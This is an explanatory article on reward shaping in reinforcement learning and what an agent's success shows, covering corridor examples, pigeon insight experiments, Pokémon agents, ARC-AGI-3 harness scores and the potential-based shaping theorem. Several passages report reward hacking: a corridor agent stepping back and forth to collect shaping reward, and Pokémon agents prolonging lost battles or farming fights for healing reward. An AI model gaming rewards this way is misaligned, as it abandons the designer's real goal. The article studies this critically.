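# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning and what an agent's success shows about generalisation

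## What it means to say that a trained agent has succeeded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, is called its environment. Reward shaping means giving the agent extra reward for steps that the designer thinks lead towards the goal. Some agents learn nothing without it. But the extra reward can also supply much of the solution, so saying that an agent "succeeded" may mean quite different things depending on what its designer put into the reward.

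### A corridor with a goal at the end

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and its goal is cell 10. The agent's *state* is its current situation, here the number of its cell. In each state it has two *actions*, a step left or a step right, though a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, such as "always step right" or "toss a coin". After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, which is 1 on the step that reaches cell 10 and ends the episode, and 0 on every other step.

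Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The common way to do this is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal receives the reward of 1 on the tenth step, for a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. An agent that wanders and arrives on the hundredth step gets a return of about 0.37. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy from there on. For "always step right", the value is 1 in cell 9, 0.99 in cell 8, and so on down to 0.91 in cell 0. An agent with good estimates of these values can find its way by stepping to the neighbouring cell with the higher value, and many learning methods work by improving such estimates.

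The reward in this corridor is *sparse*, meaning that the agent receives it only when it completes the task. Until then every reward is zero, so an agent that knows nothing has nothing to learn from and must first reach the goal by luck. If it chooses left or right by coin toss, this takes 110 steps on average, or 10,100 in a corridor ten times as long. If every step left instead sent the agent back to cell 0, as a fall does in many video games, it would need ten steps right in a row. That would take 2,046 steps on average, and twenty in a row would take about 2.1 million.

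A designer who cannot wait that long might give the agent a reward of 0.1 for every step right. This is a *shaping reward*, which is added to the task's own reward to guide learning. It turns the sparse reward into a *dense* one, which arrives at many or all steps. Gautam Reddy and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2016 when training a simulated glider to climb in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each episode for the altitude it had gained, and it failed to learn in episodes of realistic length. It learned when they rewarded it every second for the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind around it. They still judged the glider by the altitude it gained, which was their *task metric*, the measure of what the designer wants.

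Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's widely used textbook advises against putting such guidance into the reward. Designers should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should get reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, because otherwise it might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game. Knowledge about how to play can go elsewhere, for instance into the program's starting policy or a first guess at its value function. The 0.1 for each step right breaks this rule because it reflects the designer's opinion about the route. Still, the same textbook describes shaping in the older sense, from animal training, as effective and sometimes indispensable. The rule works better as a measure of how far a designer has departed from a plain statement of the goal than as a prohibition.

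### From animal training to robots

The word "shaping" comes from B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who studied how rewards change the behaviour of animals. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the method to a day in 1943 on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, when Skinner and his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to bowl. They planned to reward the bird when it swiped at a small wooden ball with its beak, but it didn't swipe. So they decided to reward anything that slightly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and to require a closer approximation each time. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of its box. Skinner first used the term "shaping" in print in 1951.

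The next year the American magazine *LOOK* brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall so that he could judge how high the dog's head rose, and gave her meat for reaching higher and higher stripes. The training took twenty minutes. Peterson suspects from the photographs that Agnes had learned to jump at the stripes. He also doubts that every breed could have done it so quickly, because Dalmatians jump so readily. The published pictures fit both "she runs up walls" and "she jumps at the highest stripe", and Skinner could only have found out which was right by testing her on a bare wall.

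Researchers applied shaping to machines in the early 1990s. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Barto taught a simulated robot hand to press keys through a series of easier requirements. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used a trainer's rewards to convey suggestions to a small mobile robot. Maja Matarić trained a group of four robots to forage, rewarding them for several kinds of event along the way and for measured progress during a behaviour.

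Once Skinner's pigeon could swipe at the ball, he stopped rewarding it for just looking. In much of the later work, however, the shaping reward stays in place throughout training, on top of the task's own reward, and the agent can go on collecting it. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one family of these added rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but many shaping rewards fall outside that family. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) list design effort, a loss of autonomy in the agent and the risk of altering the optimal solution among the drawbacks of shaping. They proposed letting the agent learn its shaping rewards from a series of easier, related tasks.

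### The pigeons and the banana

An experiment with birds shows most clearly how much a success can owe to training. It drew on a problem that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set for six chimpanzees and described in 1917. He hung a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and left a wooden crate about two and a half metres away. All six jumped for the banana and failed to reach it. Then one of them, after pacing for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate, jumped from it and pulled the banana down. Köhler took the pause and the sudden, unbroken solution as signs of insight rather than trial and error.

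Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave the same problem to eleven pigeons. Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things. The experimenters had taught the birds any such skills they had. The full course of training had three parts.

The first was directional pushing. Each bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the experimenters moved to random positions along the base of the chamber wall. They shaped this in stages, rewarding aimless pushes at first, then pecks at the spot, then pushes towards the spot while a thin wire guided the box, and finally pushes from increasing distances without the wire. They also withheld reward for pushing when the spot was absent until the bird stopped doing it (extinction). The three birds whose times are reported took one, four and eight weeks to learn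 the skill. The banana, a seven-centimetre replica, was never in the chamber during these lessons.

In separate lessons, each bird learned to climb onto the box, now fixed to the floor, and peck the banana hanging above it. Finally, the experimenters left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped flying or jumping at it. For the test, they hung the banana 41 centimetres from the floor, put the box elsewhere in the chamber and removed the green spot. Other birds took the same test after only part of the training.

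| Training | Birds | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, jumping extinguished | 4 | All four solved it |
| Pecking the banana but no climbing, jumping extinguished | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |
| Climbing and pecking but no pushing, jumping extinguished | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Climbing and pecking, pushing without a target, jumping extinguished | 2 | Pushed the box over much of the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
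| Pushing towards the spot, climbing and pecking, jumping not extinguished | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it at about 7 minutes |

Three of the four fully trained birds behaved almost identically. Each stretched beneath the banana and looked back and forth between banana and box as if confused. Then it suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, corrected its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The fourth bird took 24 minutes, and solved the problem just under four minutes after the experimenters dimmed some very bright film lighting. People who watched the tapes often asked "Did the pigeon really do that?" and credited the pigeons with a wide range of human thoughts and emotions.

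Epstein and colleagues explain the performance without appealing to insight. On their account, the apparent confusion was a competition between two trained habits, one directed at the banana and one at the box. Attempts to reach the banana directly died out quickly because earlier training had extinguished them, and pushing took over. Once the box stood under the banana, the bird faced the scene in which it had learned to climb and peck. They admit that their account is weak on why the birds pushed *towards* the banana, since the birds had never received reward for that and the experimenters had deliberately extinguished pushing in the banana's presence. The birds must have generalised to some extent from the spot to the banana, and this also depended on training. Birds that could push towards the spot but had never learned to peck the banana did not push towards the banana until they had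 learned to peck it.

With only one or two birds per training history, any single comparison is weakly supported, and Epstein and colleagues say only that the missing skills were "probably" critical. The broad result has held up, however. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, reports a bird that combined four separately trained skills when the box was behind a door it had to open first. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the original test with two new birds and found by accident how much a detail of training can matter. They had not extinguished the first bird's pushing in the absence of the target, and it pushed the box around for twenty minutes, often close to the banana, without climbing up. After six sessions that included this step and a short delay before each reward, the same bird solved the problem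 in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box nearer to the banana.

Cook and Fowler then added a second box, with a funnel and blunt spikes on top so that no bird could stand on it. A bird that understood what the box was for should have ignored the useless one. One pigeon, which had solved the single-box problem, pushed both boxes about and never reached the banana in two tests. Another reached it in all three of its two-box tests, but moved both boxes a good deal and took between 57 and 262 seconds, compared with 24 seconds with one box. The test was hard because the birds had practised standing on a differently coloured box and had no direct experience of standing on either of these. Even so, the result counts against the interpretation that viewers of the 1984 tapes found natural. A film of a bird solving the problem leaves out the weeks of lessons that supplied nearly every part of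 the solution, and the small change in the problem that would have disrupted it.

### Four claims in one word

"The agent succeeded" can carry any of four claims:

- The claim about return: the agent obtains high reward where it was trained.
- The claim about the task: the agent does what the designer intended where it was trained.
- The claim about learning: the learning method found the solution and was not given it.
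- The claim about transfer: the agent's competence carries over to conditions it was not trained on.

In the corridor, the claim about return can be true while the claim about the task is false. If the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for each step right and nothing for a step left, as before, and there is no time limit, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of 1.87. An agent that walks to cell 9 and then steps back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever has a return of 5.41, the highest any policy can get. A good learning method will therefore find this second policy, which never reaches the goal, and the field calls this reward hacking.

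The designer notices and starts to subtract 0.1 for each step left. Stepping back and forth no longer yields a net reward, and the agent reaches the goal every time, so the claim about the task is now true. But in every cell, the correct action is also the one with the higher immediate reward, so an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward, would learn the same policy. As a claim about learning, "it found the way to the goal" is false, because the designer wrote the route into the reward cell by cell and the learning method only had to find out which of two numbers was larger.

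Without any shaping, the agent wanders until it reaches cell 10 by chance, and over many episodes it learns to go there directly. It has found the route without being given it, but its policy may be no more than "step right in every cell". If so, when the goal is moved to the left end and the agent starts in the middle, it walks to the right-hand wall and stays there. This can happen even if the agent's state includes the goal's position, because "go right" and "go to the goal" led to the same moves and earned the same reward during training. In that case, the claim about learning is true even though the claim about transfer is false.

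A later claim on the list also does not guarantee an earlier one, so each claim needs its own evidence. The policy that the designer dictated step by step works well in a corridor of a thousand cells, so competence can transfer even when the learning method has discovered nothing. Under the first shaping reward, the agent that reaches the goal gets about a third of the return it could have got.

To check a claim that an agent found a solution or that its skill generalised, we need to know what it found or what the skill generalised to. The fully trained pigeons were taught to push the box and to climb, but not to combine the two, so whether they "found the solution" depends on whether that means the separate actions or their combination. Their skill carried over to a box in a new place but, in Cook and Fowler's tests, much less well to a choice between two boxes.

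## Listing the help the designer gave

In the corridor, the designer used the reward to give away the route, but there are other ways to do so. The designer could start the agent in cell 9, where one step right finishes the task, and move the start back a cell whenever the agent improves. The designer could also end the episode at the first step left, or replace the two steps with two longer actions, "run to the left wall" and "run to the right wall", so that an agent choosing between them by coin toss reaches the goal in two tries on average. In all three cases, the reward is still 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the designer could truthfully call it sparse.

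*Environment shaping* is help given through observations, actions, starting states, episode endings or task order, rather than through reward. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use the term more broadly, to include reward. They also distinguish shaping from modelling. Any designer has to model the robot and its surroundings, and shaping begins when the designer changes that model to make learning easier.

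### Eight places to look

The list starts with the reward, and a judge needs its whole formula, including the weights. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), the reward for each turn of a battle is the sum of net damage, half the net gain in status conditions such as poisoning, net knockouts, and 100 times the result of the battle. The researchers meant the weights to make winning matter most, but they saw agents use healing moves to prolong battles they had clearly lost.

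Simulated robots often get help through what they sense and what they control. Anymal, a four-legged robot in a popular set of training tasks called IsaacGymEnvs, observes its speed relative to its own body and the direction of gravity, which the designers compute from the simulator's raw record. In the same set, the Allegro robot hand chooses target angles for its finger joints, and a hand-written controller smooths these targets and computes the motor forces.

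Park and colleagues also collect cases where designers helped the agent by choosing how episodes start, when they end and the order of tasks. To train a downward-facing hand to turn objects, researchers first trained a separate policy to grasp them, then started episodes from the grasps it produced. A simulated humanoid's episode ends when its torso falls below a set height, so it spends no time practising on the floor. Designers who want a four-legged robot to run fast may command slow speeds first and raise them gradually.

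Demonstrations are recorded solutions for the agent to imitate. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) first learned to predict human experts' moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play, without human games, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The demonstrations were therefore unnecessary, but AlphaGo's success alone could not have shown this.

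Pre-training is the hardest kind of help to list because a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text before reinforcement learning begins, and outsiders rarely know what was in it. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the game *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Walkthroughs of that game are common online, and the model was very probably trained on some.

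| Where help can enter | What to ask if the authors don't state it |
|---|---|
| Reward | What are all the terms and weights, and how does the agent do on the task metric without each term? |
| Observations | Which inputs did the designers compute, and would the agent have them outside the simulator? |
| Actions | What does one action set off, and what hand-written code runs before it takes effect? |
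| Starting states | Where do training episodes begin, and do tests begin in the same places? |
| Episode endings | What ends an episode apart from success and a time limit? |
| Task order | Which tasks came first, and who decided when to move on? |
| Demonstrations | Did the agent imitate a recorded solution, or get reward for resembling one? |
| Pre-training | Could the training data have included this task, its solution or advice about it? |

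The answers are often in the published code. If they aren't there either, the entry is best recorded as "unknown", because authors tend to leave out what they consider routine.

### Taking the help away

Park and colleagues argue that environment shaping, more than the learning algorithm, is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in robotics. Practitioners mostly leave the algorithm at its default settings and adjust the environment until training works. Standard benchmarks already include such adjustments, which makes them "artificially easy".

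To test this, they used three IsaacGymEnvs tasks: the Allegro hand turning an object, the humanoid running, and Anymal moving at a commanded velocity. They removed one kind of help at a time, trained a policy, and tested every policy in an environment with no shaping. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Training environment | Allegro hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
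|---|---|---|---|
| All help present | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor commands | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early endings | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

Someone who checked only the reward would badly underestimate how much the humanoid relied on the designer's help. The humanoid kept 69% of its score with a sparse reward, but less than 1% with raw motor commands and none of it with raw observations.

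A large drop in score when the help is removed shows that training needed the help, but not that the help contained the solution. The humanoid's shaped actions were motor forces multiplied by a scaling factor, which contains very little information about how to run. The results are also less consistent than the argument based on them suggests. Park and colleagues write that early endings significantly improved training in all three tasks, but Anymal did just as well without them. The hand's score more than tripled when it trained on a single goal. Their table doesn't show how much scores varied across training runs, so the small differences may be noise.

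Removing one item at a time also does not show how the items work together. Park and colleagues had Eureka, a system in which a language model (here GPT-4) writes and revises reward code, design parts of the Anymal task. On a measure where the human design scored 0.973, Eureka scored 0.986 when it wrote only the reward, 0.967 for only the observations and 0.982 for only the actions. Its score fell to 0.196 when it wrote the reward and observations together, and to 0.536 for the reward and actions. When asked for all three, GPT-4 produced no working code. A current model might do much better, but the experiment is a good reason to ask who designed the rest of the task when researchers report that a machine designed the reward.

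### Pokémon Red, item by item

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, describe their design in enough detail for a full inventory. *Pokémon Red* is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player walks from town to town, catching creatures and training them for battles. The agent's task was roughly the first fifth of the game, up to the end of the storyline in Cerulean City. Its reward had four terms:

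| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each trainer battle won or story step completed |
| Exploration | 0.005 for each map square new to the episode |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of health regained, summed over the team |
| Levels | 0.5 per level until the team's levels total 22, then 0.125 per level |

The 22 is the designers' estimate of a reasonable level for facing Misty, the gym leader in Cerulean City. The designers also helped the agent in ways other than the reward. The agent skipped the opening errands, which involve backtracking, and started with Squirtle, a creature with an advantage over the first gym leader, Brock. It saw a small map of the squares it had visited and a list of completed events. Each button press lasted just long enough to move one square, and each completed event extended the episode by 2,048 steps.

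With all this help, the agent beat Brock in 99% of test episodes and reached Cerulean City in 85%. It beat Misty in 27% and never finished the whole segment, which skilled human players completed in all 30 of their playthroughs.

Without the exploration term, the agent visited about 35 squares and achieved no milestones. When the term was ten times larger, the agent beat Brock in only 4% of episodes, because it avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking.

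The healing term caused the most harm. Restoring one creature from nothing to full health earned 2.5, more than any story event, and the agent lost no reward when a creature got hurt. This is the same flaw as rewarding steps right in the corridor without penalising steps left. An agent that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave almost endlessly, as each side drained health from the other. It healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for the Squirtle agent, and never reached Cerulean City. Without the healing term, the Bulbasaur agent got there in 26% of episodes. But removing the term from the Squirtle agent cut its wins against Misty from 27% to 7%, so the term wasn't simply a mistake.

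Removing the level term raised the average from 4.19 milestones to 4.60 out of 7, though the runs varied too much to be sure of the difference. Even the event term had a side effect when Pleines and colleagues let the agent choose its first creature. The agent consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against Brock, because Charmander was one or two button presses nearer and so brought the reward for choosing sooner. Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, and their discount factor of 0.997 reduces a reward at that distance to about one eight-thousandth of its original value.

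No version of the agent got past a tree that blocks the way to the third gym. The player has to find an item, teach a creature to cut, and use the skill from a menu, none of which the game has required before. Pleines and colleagues think the agent would need an additional reward to do this. The agent learned to navigate and fight without rewards for specific button presses, but much of its guidance about where to go next came from the designers' list of events. The experiment gives no evidence about transfer, since every episode began from the same state, and Pleines and colleagues say they did not address generalisation.

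Later work on the game added help and set more modest goals. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that earlier agents often got stuck in loops or pressed menu buttons pointlessly. They added mechanisms to counter both problems, along with a dense reward, to train agents to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle.

### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

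François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC tests, gave a general argument for taking such inventories in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task, he argued, says little about general ability, because a designer can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages, each task contributes

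skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution that the system has before training, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the solution needed at test time is missing from the best solution for the training situations. If the test and training situations are the same, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score contributes nothing. Chollet defines these amounts by the lengths of the shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general. So the formula is useful for comparing systems, but we can't use it to calculate a number for the Pokémon agent.

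An obvious reply is that every learner needs priors. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well must make assumptions that suit its problems. People rely on priors too. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed the graphics of a simple game so that players could no longer rely on familiar objects and their meanings. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from about 2.

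Chollet accepts the point. He wants tests to state which priors they assume, and to assume only those that people have from early childhood, such as a grasp of objects, numbers and basic geometry. The length of the inventory therefore matters less than how many other tasks each item would help with. A network built to recognise the same shape anywhere on a screen is useful in thousands of games, while a reward for the story events of *Pokémon Red* is useful only in that game.

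In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose the opposing view that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and generalisation. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rivals, though it gets no separate reward for doing so. Their evidence includes AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, which developed a wide range of tactics and strategies in chess and Go when rewarded only for the result of the game.

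On this view, an agent can't get high reward in a complicated world by memorising answers, because it keeps meeting situations it has never seen. Chollet would ask how much experience the agent needed to earn that reward and whether its skill extends beyond that world. AlphaZero doesn't show which side is right, since it trained separately for each game and was given the rules of each. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, so their hypothesis is compatible with almost any failure so far. Neither side has reason to be impressed by a corridor agent rewarded for every correct step, because the environment is too simple to demand general abilities and the designer has built the correct route into the reward.

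### Help and scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests Chollet's argument in practice, using turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) emphasises novel games because earlier ARC tests became vulnerable to training data aimed at them. When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

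A language model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it the game state and manages its memory. Chollet's rule, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, excludes harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. It allows general settings available to all of a provider's customers. The rule came out of a dispute in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising old context.

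ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, now reports two kinds of score. Its Standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for that model. Faisal (2026) gives the newer Standard scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

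| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*. That table doesn't name the harness, but its figures for the other models match those for the Provider Adapter. Neither column includes help written for these games. The gap between the columns measures the value of a better memory, which would be useful in almost any long task.

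A custom harness can raise an agent's score with skill supplied by the designer. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, but the 100% was on the public games, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The benchmark's technical report describes a harness built around a few public games that took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize entered a clear example of this on its own community leaderboard, a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human intelligence built in as possible. A copy of the leaderboard, *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, lists it at 95.3%, compared with 5.2% for an adapted general-purpose agent.

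Competitors can also give their agents a lot of help without training them on the test games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition and lists what went into it. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, and record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They never update the model's weights on the test games, although one selected entry switches after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to the combination of many such choices rather than to any single component.

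GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In Chollet's terms, this is strong evidence that it needed little experience of each game. The action count doesn't measure how much the model brought from pre-training or from any earlier practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it does not call the model a general intelligence and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

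## How a shaping reward can contain the solution

Shaping rewards of a certain form provably leave the best policy for a task unchanged. If a judge asks about the reward, designers who used this form can correctly say that it didn't alter the goal. That doesn't show that the agent worked out the policy for itself, because the added reward can still contain enough information to indicate the right action at every step.

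### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called the *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the discounted change in this score on top of the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form of added reward does so in every environment.

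To see why F is safe, suppose that an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its shaping rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second. The same happens between every bracket and the next, so the sum folds up like a telescope and leaves only its two ends:

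γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at sₙ and the designer has set the potential of all end states to 0, the first term is 0. If the episode never ends, that term shrinks towards 0 as n grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return without shaping still falls 0.05 short with it.

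The cancellation also fixes the flaw in the first corridor reward, which let the agent collect 0.1 repeatedly by stepping back and forth. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in such a loop can still bring a positive reward. But an agent that circles forever gets the same total shaping reward as one that walks to the goal.

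In the same review, Bahrpeyma asks separately whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one and whether the shaped problem is easier. The 1999 theorem answers the first question. There is much less theory about the second, although the claim about learning depends on it.

### A potential that solves the corridor

Suppose a shorter corridor has cells 0 to 5, a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy is to step right in every cell. Its value function, V*, gives the best return available from each cell, which is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, and so on down to 0.6561 in cell 0. V* is 0 in cell 5 because the episode is over.

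Now suppose the designer uses V* itself as the potential. From cell 2, a step right earns nothing from the task and 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 from shaping. A step left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539. On the last step into cell 5, the shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 cancels the task's reward of 1.

| Cell | V* | Total reward for a step right | Total reward for a step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0 | −0.0656 |
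| 1 | 0.7290 | 0 | −0.1385 |
| 2 | 0.8100 | 0 | −0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9000 | 0 | −0.1710 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 0 | −0.1900 |

The same pattern appears in any environment. For any action, the task's reward plus γV*(s′) is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the return from the best action. The total reward is the first return minus the second, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, by the amount of return lost. If the environment is random, this holds on average. In chess, the player would receive a negative reward immediately after every mistake.

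An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore solve the task. Without shaping, an agent that starts in cell 0 and chooses each move by coin toss needs 30 steps on average to reach its first reward, or 2,550 if the goal is 50 cells away. In the simplest methods, that first success changes only the estimate for the final step, and the information spreads back towards the start cell by cell over later episodes.

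With V* as the potential, the agent has to do almost no searching. Suppose the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each cell, starts them all at 0, and always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random when they are equal. The estimate for a step right stays at 0, while the estimate for a step left drops below 0 the first time the agent tries it. The agent therefore steps left at most once in each cell during training. It reaches the goal for the first time within 14 steps, or within 149 if the goal is 50 cells away.

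Both agents can end up with the same policy, and by the theorem both rewards have the same optimal policies. But the designer had to know the way to the goal to calculate V*, and the agent gets this knowledge through the reward, one step at a time. A guarantee about the optimal policy is therefore no evidence for the claim about learning. It does support the claim about the task, because an agent that gets the highest possible shaped return also does the task as well as possible. A judge can easily confuse the two claims, since a potential with a proof looks more respectable than a reward of 0.1 for each step right and −0.1 for each step left, although both show the agent the correct action in every cell of this corridor.

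### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different value estimates. The proof concerns methods that keep *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a common method of this kind, stores them in a table. When action a in state s brings the reward r and leads to state s′, the learner makes the update

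Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

One such learner receives the shaping reward F. Another receives no shaping, but its Q-values in each state s start higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, every entry in one table changes by the same amount as the matching entry in the other.

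The proof is by induction. Suppose the two learners' changes have matched so far. The unshaped learner's entries are then still higher by the potential, so the bracketed term in its update contains an extra γΦ(s′) from the next state and an extra −Φ(s) from the current one. Their sum, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping reward that the shaped learner has just received. The bracketed terms are therefore equal, and so are the next changes.

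The two learners also act alike if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, because the extra Φ(s) is the same for every action there. The most common rules for choosing actions work this way, such as taking the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise.

In the corridor, shaping with V* is equivalent to giving the agent the correct value of every cell before its first episode. In cell 2, both actions start at 0.81. With α = 1, a single step left lowers the estimate for left to 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561, while a step right leaves the estimate for right at 0.81. The gap is 0.1539, the same as before. Because the shaped agent's table starts at zero, a researcher could describe it as having learned from scratch, though nobody would say this of an agent that started with these values.

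The result also qualifies Sutton and Barto's advice to keep knowledge about the route out of the reward and put it, for instance, into an initial guess at the value function. That may be a cleaner design, but where the proof applies, the agent has just as much to learn either way.

The proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Wiewiora extends the proof to several related methods, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. For a deep network, describing a potential as "a head start in value estimates" is useful but not exact.

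### How far ahead the agent has to look

Few designers know V*, so most shaping falls somewhere between no help and a full solution. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed a scale for this called the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback.

Under the exact definition, a task has reward horizon H if two conditions hold in every state that the optimal policy may visit. First, an agent that finds the best plan for the next H steps, ignoring everything later, must have at most a small chance of picking the wrong first action. Second, the gap in return between the best plan and the others must be large enough, relative to the random variation in returns, for the agent to identify the best plan in a reasonable number of tries.

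Without shaping, the corridor with cells 0 to 5 has a reward horizon of 5, so an agent in cell 0 that plans only four steps ahead finds no reward on any path. Using V* as the potential reduces the reward horizon to 1.

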